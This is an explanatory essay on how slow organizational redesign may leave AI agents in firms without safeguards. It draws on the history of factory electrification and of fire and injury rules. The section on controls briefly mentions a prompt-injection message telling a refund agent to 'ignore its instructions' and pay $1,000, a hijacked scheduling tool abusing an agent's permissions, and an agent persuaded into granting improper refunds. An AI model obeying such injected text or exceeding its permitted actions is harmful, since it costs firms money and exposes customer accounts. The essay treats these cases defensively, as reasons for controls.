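# Organizational redesign lags and the safe deployment of AI agents in firms

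## What does a redesign lag have to do with the safety of AI agents?

A redesign lag is the time between buying a technology and reorganizing work to use it well. Economists and historians use it to explain why new technologies often take so long to raise productivity. In the standard example, factory owners bought electric motors decades before they rebuilt their plants around them. The usual account is that the large gains came only with the rebuilding, though historians still dispute parts of it. Economists have since applied the idea to computers, and now to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions in software.

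Slow reorganization may make a technology less safe as well as delay its returns. A firm can put an agent to work in an afternoon, but it must also decide what the agent may access or change, who checks its work and what happens when it makes a mistake. These are decisions about how the firm runs, and if firms make them as slowly as factory owners changed their buildings, agents could work for years without adequate safeguards.

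### What an agent does inside a firm

Definitions of an agent vary, as Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but they share a core idea. In the most precise version, from *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a language model determines which actions to take, how many and in what order while the task is under way. Ordinary business software is not an agent because it follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. A simple chatbot is not an agent either, according to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, because its model does not control the workflow.

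Approving refunds is an ordinary job for an AI agent. OpenAI's guide lists it among the tasks that suit agents, since it involves judgment and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. Agents are also common in customer service. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports that nearly two-thirds of more than 2,500 industry leaders already had them running, according to a survey commissioned by the communications company Sinch.

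Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken. An AI agent looks up the order, reads the shop's refund policy, perhaps asks for a photograph, and decides whether the policy covers the claim. If it does, the agent has the payment system refund the money, updates the customer's record and sends a confirmation. A chatbot would have explained the policy and left the rest to a clerk. The agent takes in the result of each action before choosing the next, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this cycle as the mark of an agent.

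How much damage the refund agent could do depends on its action space, meaning the tools and systems it can reach and what it may do in them, and on its autonomy, meaning how far it proceeds without a person. IMDA separates the two, and the shop can set them independently. It could connect the agent to the payment system and have a clerk confirm every refund, or let the agent work alone with permission only to read orders.

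The model chooses its next step based partly on the customer's message, which is an obvious weak point. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Agents can also fail without an attacker. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes an agent that a customer talked into an improper refund. The customer then left a glowing review, and the agent began granting refunds more freely. Amla does not name the firm, and Kyndryl sells services for governing agents, so the story illustrates a failure but does not show how common it is.

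Wide access makes each of these failures more harmful. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes a similar hypothetical case. A firm gives a support agent broad access at the start and connects an outside scheduling tool without a proper review. An attacker takes over the tool, uses the agent's standing permissions to reach customer accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

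An agent can also weaken a firm's existing safeguards. Many financial controls depend on dividing a task between people, so that one clerk approves a refund and another pays it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, accounting and payments can combine those separate roles in a single identity.

### The controls it needs

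A control is any safeguard a firm uses to keep an agent's actions within bounds. The refund agent needs at least six controls. Part of each may come as a built-in control, which the maker of the model or software supplies and the firm gets without reorganizing. The firm has to create the rest.

| Control | For the refund agent | What the maker can supply | What the firm must create |
|---|---|---|---|
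| Register of agents | An entry showing what it does and what it can reach | An identity for each agent and a directory to hold it | A complete list, including agents that a department set up for itself |
| Limited access rights | Reads only the order in question; refunds only to the original card, up to a cap | Permission settings and spending caps | A decision about what the job requires, and tidy permissions in older systems |
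| Approval steps | Refunds above a set sum wait for a person | A function that pauses the agent | The sum, and reviewers with the time and authority to refuse |
| Logs and monitoring | A record of each lookup and payment; an alert when refunds jump | Logging and alert software | A view of what a normal week looks like, and someone who acts on alerts |
| A way to stop and undo | Cuts off payments and corrects wrong refunds | An off switch | Staff who can still process refunds by hand, and a procedure for recovering money |
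| A named owner | A manager who answers for the agent's refunds | A field for the name | The appointment, and the power that goes with it |

An approval step depends on both software and people. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a built-in function that pauses an agent before a sensitive action until a person approves or rejects it. The company's guide recommends human sign-off for large refunds, at least until the firm has grounds to trust the agent. The software cannot determine what counts as a large refund for a particular shop or how long a reviewer has for each case. IMDA warns that people tend to over-trust a system that has worked well so far, and that reviewing every action becomes impractical at scale.

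The six agencies divide the work similarly, addressing their advice on design mainly to developers and their advice on deployment and daily operation to vendors and the organizations that run the agents. They also tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, nonsensitive tasks. A refund agent with access to customer records and payments already fits that advice poorly.

### Two lags, measured separately

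The control lag is the time between a firm giving agents a kind of work and having functioning controls for it. It starts and ends at different events from the redesign lag, though the two are easy to confuse because both describe a firm catching up with a technology it already uses.

Two invented shops each buy a refund agent in January. The first lets it handle refunds under $50 and has caps, logs, an owner and an approval step working by March, but leaves the rest of its refund department unchanged for two more years. Its control lag is two months and its redesign lag is over two years. The second shop immediately closes its refund desk, moves the clerks elsewhere and sends every claim to the agent. Eighteen months later, an auditor discovers that nobody has been reviewing the payments. This shop had almost no redesign lag, but its control lag is at least eighteen months, and the quick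 redesign made matters worse by removing the clerks who might have noticed odd claims.

A firm can also have no control lag. IMDA's framework includes an account by Dayos, a company that sells business automation, of how it replaced its own IT help desk software with an agent. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad an error would be, whether the firm could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It isn't allowed to handle the riskiest 10%. Dayos says the replacement took 45 days. A software company changing its own help desk is a very easy case, and Dayos has a product to sell, but the example does show that a firm can put controls in place before it deploys an agent.

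The control lag also restarts whenever the work changes. If the first shop raises the agent's limit from $50 to $500 in June, the March controls may no longer be enough, and the shop must measure the lag again from June. A firm might go through one large reorganization and dozens of these smaller control lags.

### The argument under test

The case for expecting unsafe deployment runs in five steps.

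1. New technologies pay off only after firms redesign work around them. The history of electrification is the main evidence, and the dispute among historians bears directly on this step.
2. That redesign is slow. Here the evidence is the pace of change in electrified factories, together with estimates of intangible capital, the lasting but non-physical assets, such as processes and training, that firms build around a new technology.
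3. Controls are part of the redesign. The history of industrial safety offers one test. Another is to go through the controls one by one and ask which of them a firm can switch on and which require new roles and procedures.
4. Firms deploy agents before they redesign. Surveys and usage data from 2025 and 2026 bear on this.
5. Therefore controls trail deployment. Data on the safeguards firms have in place can test this conclusion directly, whatever becomes of the earlier steps. Deloitte, for instance, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, and only 21% said their organizations had a mature model for governing agents.

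The argument depends mostly on step 3. Steps 1 and 2 concern productivity, and they have implications for safety only if firms adopt controls together with the rest of the reorganization. The most direct objection is that the controls that prevent the worst accidents may come built into the software, in which case a firm could be decades from redesigning its work and still be reasonably safe.

Step 4 also has a weakness, because a firm that has not redesigned anything may have given its agents very little to do. An agent that drafts replies for a clerk to send is in use before any redesign, but it can hardly empty the shop's bank account. The conclusion matters only if firms hand over consequential work before they redesign, as the second shop did.

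The conclusion could also be true for a different reason. Firms may neglect controls because their customers bear much of the harm when an agent fails, or because a rival has already deployed one. Controls would then trail deployment even in firms that reorganize quickly, and shortening the redesign lag would not help much.

### Why the same lag matters more when use grows fast

A control lag of a year sounds the same in any period, but its effect depends on how much agents' work grows during that year. Call exposure the share of agents' activity that working controls do not cover. Suppose activity doubles every *d* months and controls trail it by *L* months. Working controls then cover only the amount of activity that existed *L* months ago. Since activity has grown by a factor of 2^(L/d) in the meantime, the covered share is 2^(-L/d), and

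exposure = 1 − 2^(−L/d)

If the shop's agents handled 1,000 refunds a month a year ago and the number doubles every six months, they now handle 4,000 a month. With a 12-month lag, controls cover 1,000 of those, leaving 75% uncovered. If the number doubled every 24 months instead, the agents would now handle about 1,414 refunds a month, and about 29% would be uncovered.

| Control lag | Activity doubles every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
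|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 29% | 16% | 8% |
| 6 months | 50% | 29% | 16% |
| 12 months | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| 24 months | 94% | 75% | 50% |

Exposure, the share of agent activity that controls don't yet cover, depends only on the ratio of the redesign lag to the doubling time of agent use. A firm whose use of agents grows twice as fast must therefore install controls in half the time to keep the same exposure. Even at constant exposure, the amount of uncovered activity grows with use. With a doubling time of six months and a lag of 12, the shop's exposure stays at 75%, but its 3,000 uncovered refunds become 12,000 a year later.

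Deloitte's survey, in which 74% of leaders expected their companies to be using agents at least moderately by 2027, allows a rough estimate of a real doubling time. TechRadar's *A live operational risk*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Exabeam, puts the current share at 23%. If the rise takes two years, the share doubles about every 14 months, and a 12-month control lag would leave around 44% uncovered. These figures count firms, and the 74% is a forecast. Firms that already use agents will probably give them more work, so total activity may be doubling faster.

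The first of the formula's two assumptions is steady growth. Once growth slows, controls catch up, and if activity stopped growing, exposure would fall to zero after *L* months. Growth in the share of firms using agents must slow eventually, because the share cannot pass 100%.

The second assumption, that controls cover exactly the activity that existed *L* months ago, is the less realistic of the two. A refund cap in the payment software applies to every refund, however many there are, so exposure stays low if growth consists of more of the same work. But two clerks who checked 1,000 refunds carefully cannot check 4,000 as carefully, so human review that was adequate a year ago may no longer be. The formula fits best when growth comes from new kinds of work that each need their own controls.

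Exposure also counts every action equally, whatever is at stake. A shop with firm controls on all refunds above $500 and none on the rest might have an exposure of 95% and lose very little money. Another shop could have firm controls on 95% of its refunds but not on the few largest, and be in far more danger.

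## Did electrification pay off only after factories were redesigned?

Step 1 of the argument is that new technologies pay off only after firms redesign work around them. The main evidence for it is the electrification of American factories. The usual account dates the large gains to the 1920s, when new plants designed for electric motors became common. Much of this account holds up, but recent studies with better data place some of the gains about twenty years earlier and attribute a good part of the delay to the price of electric power.

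### From one engine to a motor on every machine

A steam-powered factory of the 1880s usually had a single engine. It turned line shafts, long iron or steel rods that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts and then to the machines. Devine (1983) reconstructs the system in *From Shafts to Wires* from the reports of engineers who worked with it. Machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and turning the shafts and belts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop an entire room. Operators oiled the bearings and tightened the belts themselves, and a large plant had thousands of feet of shafting and belting to maintain.

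Manufacturers began by changing only the engine. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, electricity from a dam upriver ran motors in the basement, next to the steam engines they replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts, so very little changed on the weaving floor. The purchase still made sense because it gave the mill cheap water power from a distant site. In 1891, steam was still cheaper for a large plant without such a site.

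Group drive went further, with one motor turning a short shaft for a single group of machines. By 1892, General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 departments. A department could work overtime without turning every shaft in the building, and a breakdown stopped one group instead of a whole floor. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%, and many owners paid lower fire insurance premiums. Because shafts no longer had to line up with a central engine, buildings could take different shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power by belt.

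The last step, unit drive, gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines, because separate motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity of one group motor. A motor on a single machine has to meet that machine's peak load, while a group motor needs only enough power for the group's average load plus a margin, since the machines rarely all run at full power at once. Ten lathes that each drew up to 5 horsepower would need 50 horsepower of separate motors, but a group motor of 7 to 10 horsepower could run them all.

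Savings on power could hardly justify that expense. Energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving on coal lowered total cost by less than 1%. Engineers came to favor unit drive because it increased output. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power of shafts and belts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30%, sometimes more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports may overstate the typical gain, because firms with disappointing results had less reason to describe them at technical meetings. But even half that gain would have been worth far more than the savings on coal.

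The extra output had several sources. With no shafts overhead, owners could place machines in the order of the work, so material moved forward and workers handled it less. Cranes could travel through the cleared space. Belts no longer slipped, so machines ran at a steady speed. The U.S. Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its floor. A growing firm could add a department without rehanging any shafts.

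None of this came automatically with the motor, and some suppliers knew it. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation work for free.

Nobody counted how many factories used each drive system, so Devine relies on indirect evidence to date the spread of unit drive to the years after the First World War. Engineers were still debating it in 1926, when a General Electric specialist recommended group drive for many jobs. Toolmakers were slow to redesign their machines around motors, and a 1928 textbook could report only a trend in that direction. Utilities became the main suppliers of factory power only in the 1910s. Without counts of the drive systems, all the later statistical studies have to infer the redesign because they cannot measure it directly.

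### A long pause and then a surge

Devine's figures for American manufacturing, with the productivity columns rebased to 1899, show the puzzle that economists have tried to explain.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

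About two-thirds of the switch to electric motors happened before 1919, yet output per hour rose by only 28% from 1899 to 1919. It then rose by 72% from 1919 to 1929. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, began to rise at the same time.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find the same break in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs. Manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. The exception was transportation equipment, where TFP had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. A surge that wide needs a cause that affected almost every industry, and electricity is an obvious candidate. Economists call it a general-purpose technology, meaning one that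 spreads through most of the economy and leads to further inventions in its uses.

David had proposed an explanation some ten years earlier, when he compared the dynamo with the computer. He restates it in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), arguing that such technologies deliver their full gains only when many complements are in place. Complements are things that make a technology more valuable when a firm uses them with it. David's list includes new buildings and equipment, new skills, new forms of organization and new regulation. He expects putting them in place to take decades, with no guarantee of good results along the way.

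David and Wright attribute most of the delay in factories to old plant. A working steam-powered factory could go on earning money for years, so its owner had no reason to scrap it early, and many owners just added motors to what they had. Electricity also became cheap late. Utility rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17, as large central stations and regional networks took over from small generating plants. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms the opportunity to build new single-story factories laid out around unit drive.

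They treat wages as a separate cause. Relative to the general price level, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, mainly because the war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. Employers hired more carefully and kept their workers longer, which could have raised output per worker even in factories without electric motors. Some evidence suggests that electricity mattered too, since industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital, and this link grew stronger during the 1920s. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, cites growth-accounting studies, one of them by David, that credit electrification with a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing TFP from 1919 to 1929, which leaves at least half to other causes.

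### Was power too expensive, or reorganization too slow?

*Powering Up Productivity*, a working paper by Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020, revised 2024), found that firms with cheap power nearby did not wait as long as other firms for the gains from electrification. If old plant and old habits had held the gains back, both groups should have waited about equally long.

They used census returns from 1890 to 1940 for 142 industries in 134 urban areas. Utilities could not at first send electricity far at a reasonable cost, so a factory's access to cheap power depended on whether a hydroelectric plant stood nearby. The benefit disappeared beyond about 70 kilometers. Counties near a plant may have prospered for other reasons, so they compared how the gaps between industries changed in counties near a plant and in counties far from one. Flour milling, for example, used a great deal of power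 before electricity arrived, while other trades used little. If cheap electricity raised productivity, the gap between the two should have widened more in counties near a hydroelectric plant. This comparison cancels out anything that helped a whole county, or a whole industry across the country.

Access to electricity soon raised output per worker more in industries that used a lot of power than in those that used little. By 1900, having a power plant within 70 kilometers had raised it by 4% in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use relative to one at the 25th. By 1920 the difference was about 11%, and it stayed there until 1940. The data for 1880, before factories had electricity, show no such difference.

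Fiszbein and colleagues can also reproduce the older result. When they ignored location and compared only industries, as most earlier research had done, the gains appeared only in 1930. They conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable electricity, and that the need to reorganize production mattered less. They point to early adopters who overcame technical obstacles quickly. Much of the printing industry already ran on electric power by 1900. A textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, had electric motors from 1894, which reportedly had to be at least six times more powerful than any of their kind the manufacturer had made before.

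This evidence compares industries, so it cannot show how much manufacturing as a whole had gained by 1900. The measure is value added per worker, which rises when firms buy more machines, even if they use them no better than before. A rougher measure of access, based on the few plants that existed in 1900, gave much noisier results. Output per worker rose early only where firms were already large in 1890. Where firms were small, output and employment both grew, but output per worker showed no significant gain until 1940.

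The disagreement with David and Wright is also smaller than it looks, since they too think electrification gained real momentum only when utility rates fell. According to Devine, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57% of it from utilities.

Records of individual factories help separate the two explanations. The Census Bureau's factory-level returns no longer exist, so Damron used reports from North Carolina's labor department to see which factories were slow to electrify between 1905 and 1926. Factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify than those more than 70 kilometers away. Between 30 and 70 kilometers, distance made no clear difference. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships or sole owners, largely because they had more capital. These findings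 support the view that access and cost mattered.

Existing equipment also affected when mills electrified. The share of the state's cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Steam-powered mills switched sooner than water-powered ones, whose energy cost very little once the owner had paid for the wheel. New mills adopted electricity sooner than established ones, and nearly all mills that opened after 1915 started with it. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity. Three of those 19 had taken over an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

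### Did the redesign itself raise output?

Owners might have adopted electricity late and gained at once, so a slow switch does not prove that the gains came from redesign. The closest thing to direct evidence is Damron's study of cotton mills. He linked the reports for 714 mills over time, so he could compare the change in each mill after it electrified with the change in mills that did not switch in those years. This accounts for lasting differences between mills, such as a better location, but would not account for a new manager who bought motors and improved everything else in the same year.

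Electrifying raised a mill's output per worker by about 10% and its total factor productivity (TFP) by about 9%. The mills also ended up with more horsepower and spindles per worker, but this explains little of the gain in output per worker, because TFP rose nearly as much. They did not run more night shifts, and there is no clear sign that they made better cloth. Damron's inference that they rearranged their machines to move material through the mill more efficiently is reasonable, but he reached it mostly by elimination.

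He also compared mills that ran on electricity alone with mills that used it alongside steam or water. The all-electric mills produced roughly 10% more per worker than mills with no electricity. The mixed mills produced about 1% more, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the all-electric mills were the ones that had been rebuilt, this is the pattern the redesign explanation predicts.

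But a mill could buy all its power from a utility and still use it to turn the old shafts, and the reports do not record how the power reached the looms. The comparison also doesn't follow the same mills over time, so it reflects any other differences between the all-electric mills and the rest, probably including age.

Damron traced 1,140 plants in other industries between 1915 and 1920. Output per worker rose when these plants electrified, but by much less than the raw difference between electric and non-electric factories. He takes this as further evidence that redesign mattered, because an existing plant could not be rebuilt as freely as a new one could be designed. A simpler explanation is that better-run factories were more likely to electrify, so the raw difference would overstate the effect of electrification.

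Fiszbein and colleagues doubt that reorganization was the bottleneck, but they find that it took place. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, industries that used a lot of power and were near hydroelectric plants had more capital per worker, a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a larger share of low-skilled production workers. From 1910 they also employed people in a wider range of occupations. These changes suggest that firms were dividing up the work differently, though census data on jobs don't show how factories were laid out.

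Cheap electricity also seems unlikely to account for an 11% difference in output per worker if firms changed only their source of power. If energy was at most 3% of a typical factory's costs, cheaper energy could have cut those costs by at most 3%, which leaves much of the difference unexplained. This is only a rough check, since the industries that gained most also spent more than average on power.

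### Electricity without a surge

If the claim is about new technologies in general, it should also hold outside the United States. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (2014), compared electricity use per manufacturing worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War. American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones for much of the period. The European countries adopted electricity along similar paths, so if electricity reliably raises productivity, they should have had similar gains.

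Productivity gains differed considerably between countries. Where the data allowed, Ristuccia and Solomou statistically separated the long-run trend in output per worker from the business cycle. Trend growth sped up between the wars in the United States, Britain and Japan, though the American change was fairly mild next to the large swings of the 1920s and 1930s. French productivity grew faster in the 1920s and then stagnated. German growth averaged 2.1% a year before the First World War and 2.8% from 1925 to 1938, but the later figures vary too much for the difference to be statistically significant.

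They then looked at 108 British manufacturing industries between 1930 and 1935. Electricity use grew faster than employment in almost all of them. But the correlation between growth in electricity per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22, so differences in electricity use account for about 5% of the variation in productivity growth. Their rough estimates of the link with TFP were higher, around 0.39. They conclude that electrification brought no general productivity boost.

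That conclusion counts more against a guaranteed surge than against the idea that gains depend on redesign. Five years of slump and recovery is a short period, and if the benefits of electricity depend on a new factory layout, a jump in its use should not raise output right away. Defenders of the redesign explanation could also say that French and German firms bought motors without redesigning their factories, but no one has an independent measure of redesign in these countries to test this. Without one, they could explain any result by inferring from the gains themselves whether firms had redesigned.

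Evidence from Britain also gives some support to the argument about the price of power. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. David and Wright note that manufacturing TFP grew faster from 1929 to 1937 than in the late 1920s. Similarly, American productivity rose first in places with cheap electricity. But Britain's gains were much smaller than America's. Its manufacturing TFP grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War. David and Wright suspect that American firms had more experience coping with high wages and that American schools turned out more workers whom employers could easily train. Schooling also complemented electrification, and no factory owner could have provided it alone.

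### What is left of step 1

Electricity is a counterexample to the claim that new technologies pay off only after redesign. Industries with cheap power nearby were gaining by 1900, and a factory could save coal just by replacing one big engine with a few motors. Gains still seem likely to be larger when firms redesign. Crocker's reports, the North Carolina mills and the changes in occupations all fit this view, but they are indirect evidence, and David and Wright's wage explanation accounts for some of the surge without any redesign.

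The often-cited thirty-year delay is a figure for the national economy, and it includes years when electricity was too expensive to be worthwhile for many factories. Those years should not count toward the redesign lag, which begins when a firm buys the technology. The lag consists of the time owners spent running electric motors in plants designed for steam, followed by the time they took to reorganize. Where power was cheap, reorganizing seems to have taken about ten years or less, but an owner whose steam-era mill was still sound could run motors in it for much longer before starting to reorganize.

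An early payoff may not be good for safety, because it gives firms a reason to use a technology heavily before they change their roles and procedures. But if the early gains from electrification came because firms reorganized quickly, as Fiszbein and colleagues' occupational data suggest, then redesign does not have to take decades, and safeguards that depend on it might also arrive sooner. The evidence from 1900 is not detailed enough to show whether a typical factory reorganized quickly or gained without reorganizing. David and Wright warned against using the history of the dynamo to predict how fast computers would spread.

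## Did safety controls trail the machines in the age of electrification?

Fire safety rules hardly trailed the machines, but safeguards against injuries to workers came decades late. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, issued rules for electric wiring in October 1881, probably two years before anyone ran factory machinery on an electric motor. But American factories in 1900 still ran most of their gears, belts and shafts without guards, and employers didn't take up safety seriously until around 1910. The most likely reason is that insurers paid for fires, while workers and their families paid for most injuries. Technical difficulty can't explain the delay, because a gear cover is a simple device.

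### Fire rules within months

Electric light reached New England's textile mills soon after Thomas Edison's first successful bulb in 1879. Some mills used arc lamps, which made light with a continuous spark between two carbon rods and could drop hot bits of carbon onto a linty floor. The Factory Mutual companies, which insured many of the mills, kept count of the fires. The company FormLink Systems quotes an 1881 document, by way of a 1946 trade article, that reported 23 fires within six months of 65 installations. Earley (2021), in *125 and Counting*, instead reports fires in 23 of the 65 mills that the companies insured. Earley was secretary of the national electrical code committee for 30 years, but he doesn't give a source. Both versions imply roughly one fire for every three installations or mills.

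In a May 1881 letter quoted in O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, Edison told the New York underwriters that his own system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire", but they wrote rules anyway.

Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) reprints the full text of the seven requirements. Wires had to have 50% more capacity than the lamps required and a double coat of insulation, and they had to be kept a minimum distance from each other and from any metal. Arc lamps needed closed glass globes, with spark arrestors on top in mills. A building that drew its electricity from outside needed a switch where the supply came in. Owners also had to apply for permission, listing the number and kind of lamps and enclosing a three-foot sample of the wire and an electrician's certificate of how much current it could carry.

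These rules covered several of the controls that the refund agent needs. The applications gave the insurers a register of installations, the switch could stop the current, and wires had to run where the insurers' surveyors could inspect them. A mill could comply without moving any looms or shafts. The National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted the rules in 1882, and Boston's insurers issued a similar set a month later.

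The insurers had good reason to hurry. According to FM's *Our history*, the Factory Mutuals began when a mill owner named Allen took precautions against fire, asked his insurer for a lower premium and was refused. He and other owners then set up a company that insured only well-protected factories and returned any premiums left at the end of the policy term. A fire in one member's mill therefore cost the other members money, which gave them a reason to care how their neighbors wired their buildings.

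### Sixteen years to a single code

Getting everyone to use the same rules took much longer than writing them. In 1890 insurers and electrical companies met at Cape May, New Jersey, and formed a joint bureau to write one code. The bureau's president never reconvened it, and the insurers kept revising their rules without the electrical companies. William Brophy, a delegate for the electric light companies, gave this account in the 1896 minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules. By 1896 the United States had five rival codes.

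The conflicts between the codes were significant. A wire that carries too much current heats up and can set fire to the wood around it, so each code capped the current for each size of wire. For one thick size, two of the codes set the limit at 175 amperes and the National Board's set it at 218. Arthur Kennelly, the engineer whose measurements were the basis for the tables, explained that the stricter limit let the wire warm by about 10°C and the looser one by about 14°C. He considered a wire safe as long as a person could keep a hand closed around it, which is possible up to about 50°C, so even the looser limit left a margin on an ordinary summer day.

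Delegates also argued about cost. Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company warned that very high standards would "stagnate the whole business", as he thought British rules had done in London. The push for a single code was commercial as well as a matter of safety, since each change in the rules could leave electric companies with a stock of material that nobody would approve.

F. B. Crocker, the Columbia professor who later collected reports of higher output from electric drive, sat on the drafting committee. The committee sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, and in 1897 the delegates of nine national associations unanimously recommended the result. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* limited the disputed wire to 210 amperes if it had rubber insulation, much closer to the higher of the two earlier figures.

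The 1897 code already covered motors. Each one needed a switch and a device to cut off excess current, normally within sight of the machine, and a name-plate giving its capacity. Its supply wires had to have at least 50% spare capacity, because operators would inevitably overload the motor at times. Motors still provided less than 5% of factory drive in 1899, so most factories that bought them did so with a national fire code already in place. This was partly because electric lighting came first, and insurers had learned about bad wiring from it for well over a decade before motors became common.

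The code had no legal force of its own, however, so it depended on insurers, cities and customers to enforce it. In 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies advised mills to write it into every contract for electrical work. Pittsburgh enforced its wiring rules by city ordinance, and Massachusetts required each city to appoint an inspector of wires. Brophy told the conference that established contractors gave him no trouble, and that the danger came from others who underbid them, did poor work and hid it from inspectors. Nobody seems to have repeated the 1881 count to see whether fires became rarer, so the case that fire controls came early rests on the dates of the rules.

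### What the fire rules left out

The 1896 conference also discussed electric shock, and the delegates disagreed about whether it was their business. The argument began with bus bars, the thick metal conductors that carry current across a switchboard. James Ayer, another delegate for the electric light companies, thought that bare bars at low voltage endangered little besides the owner's machinery, so owners should be free to take the risk. He accepted that bare bars at high voltage endangered lives and that insulating them was sometimes worth recommending. William Merrill, who represented the insurers, said that 80% of plants had uncovered bars and that it would be hard to make them change.

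Brophy took the strictest view. Boston's wire department was legally responsible for preventing deaths as well as fires, and the public would blame its head if a bare high-voltage bar killed someone. Charles Scott of Westinghouse warned that an attendant might also get a shock from touching the frame of a faulty generator, but he suspected that this was a matter of station operation rather than fire risk.

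The finished code let stations leave bus bars bare. It recommended an insulated platform around some high-voltage machines, so that a worker couldn't touch one while standing on the ground. But rules written mainly to protect workers from electricity came much later, from the government. The Bureau of Standards, a federal agency for measurement and testing, first published its rules for people working on or near electrical equipment in August 1914. By then electric motors were providing somewhere between a quarter and half of the power that drove factory machinery. The other three parts of the Bureau's code followed in a preliminary edition in April 1915. The *Proposed National Electrical Safety Code* marked that edition "not for adoption".

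This code for electrical workers came 33 years after the first American rules against electrical fires. Some workers had protection sooner because individual power companies had their own safety rules, but until then workers had no national system like the one insurers had built to protect property.

### Accidents were cheap

Electric shock was a small part of the danger in a factory. Most of the machinery that crushed hands and caught sleeves was older than the electric motor, and employers had little financial reason to make it safer. Aldrich, a historian of work safety at Smith College, explains that injured workers had to sue for compensation, and courts usually sided with the employer if the worker had accepted the risk, had been partly at fault, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Surveys from about 1900 found that only about half of the workers killed on the job left families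 who recovered anything. The average payment was about half a year's wages.

Laws against dangerous factories already existed. The US Department of Labor dates the first to 1877 in Massachusetts, which had inspectors from 1879, and other northern industrial states soon followed. Most of the new factory commissions had too few staff and too little power to change much, so the laws did not end the control lag if ending it requires controls that work.

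Workplace injuries then became much more expensive for employers. A federal law of 1908 limited the defenses that railroads could use in court, and the cost of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for every injury at a fixed rate, regardless of fault. In exchange, workers gave up the right to sue.

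Large firms responded quickly. They put guards on machines and power sources, set up safety departments led by engineers, and formed committees of managers and workers. In 1913 they founded the National Safety Council to share what they learned. Injuries in the steel industry fell from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 11.7 in 1937–39, and deaths fell by about two-thirds. For manufacturing as a whole, the injury rate fell from 24.2 in 1926 to 14.9 in 1939.

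Some companies began improving safety before the state compensation laws. *Progressive Ideas*, a chapter of the Department of Labor's history of job safety, describes how U.S. Steel set up its own safety and compensation programs and then backed laws that would apply to everyone. The company covered its open gears, and its safety committee adopted 90% of the 6,000 suggestions it received. Its accident rate fell by 43% within a few years. This was before most states had compensation laws, so the laws can't have caused the drop. But accidents were already becoming more expensive for employers. U.S. Steel was paying for injuries through its own program, juries had begun to award more to injured workers, and companies were buying expensive liability insurance against ruinous claims. Journalists and investigators were also turning the public against dangerous employers.

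### A control that paid for itself

Railroads adopted two important safeguards when a worker's death still cost them very little. Trainmen had joined freight cars by stepping between them while they were moving, and slowed trains by riding on the cars and working the brakes by hand. By about 1887 George Westinghouse had adapted his passenger air brake to long freight trains, and around the same time Eli Janney developed a coupler that locked automatically.

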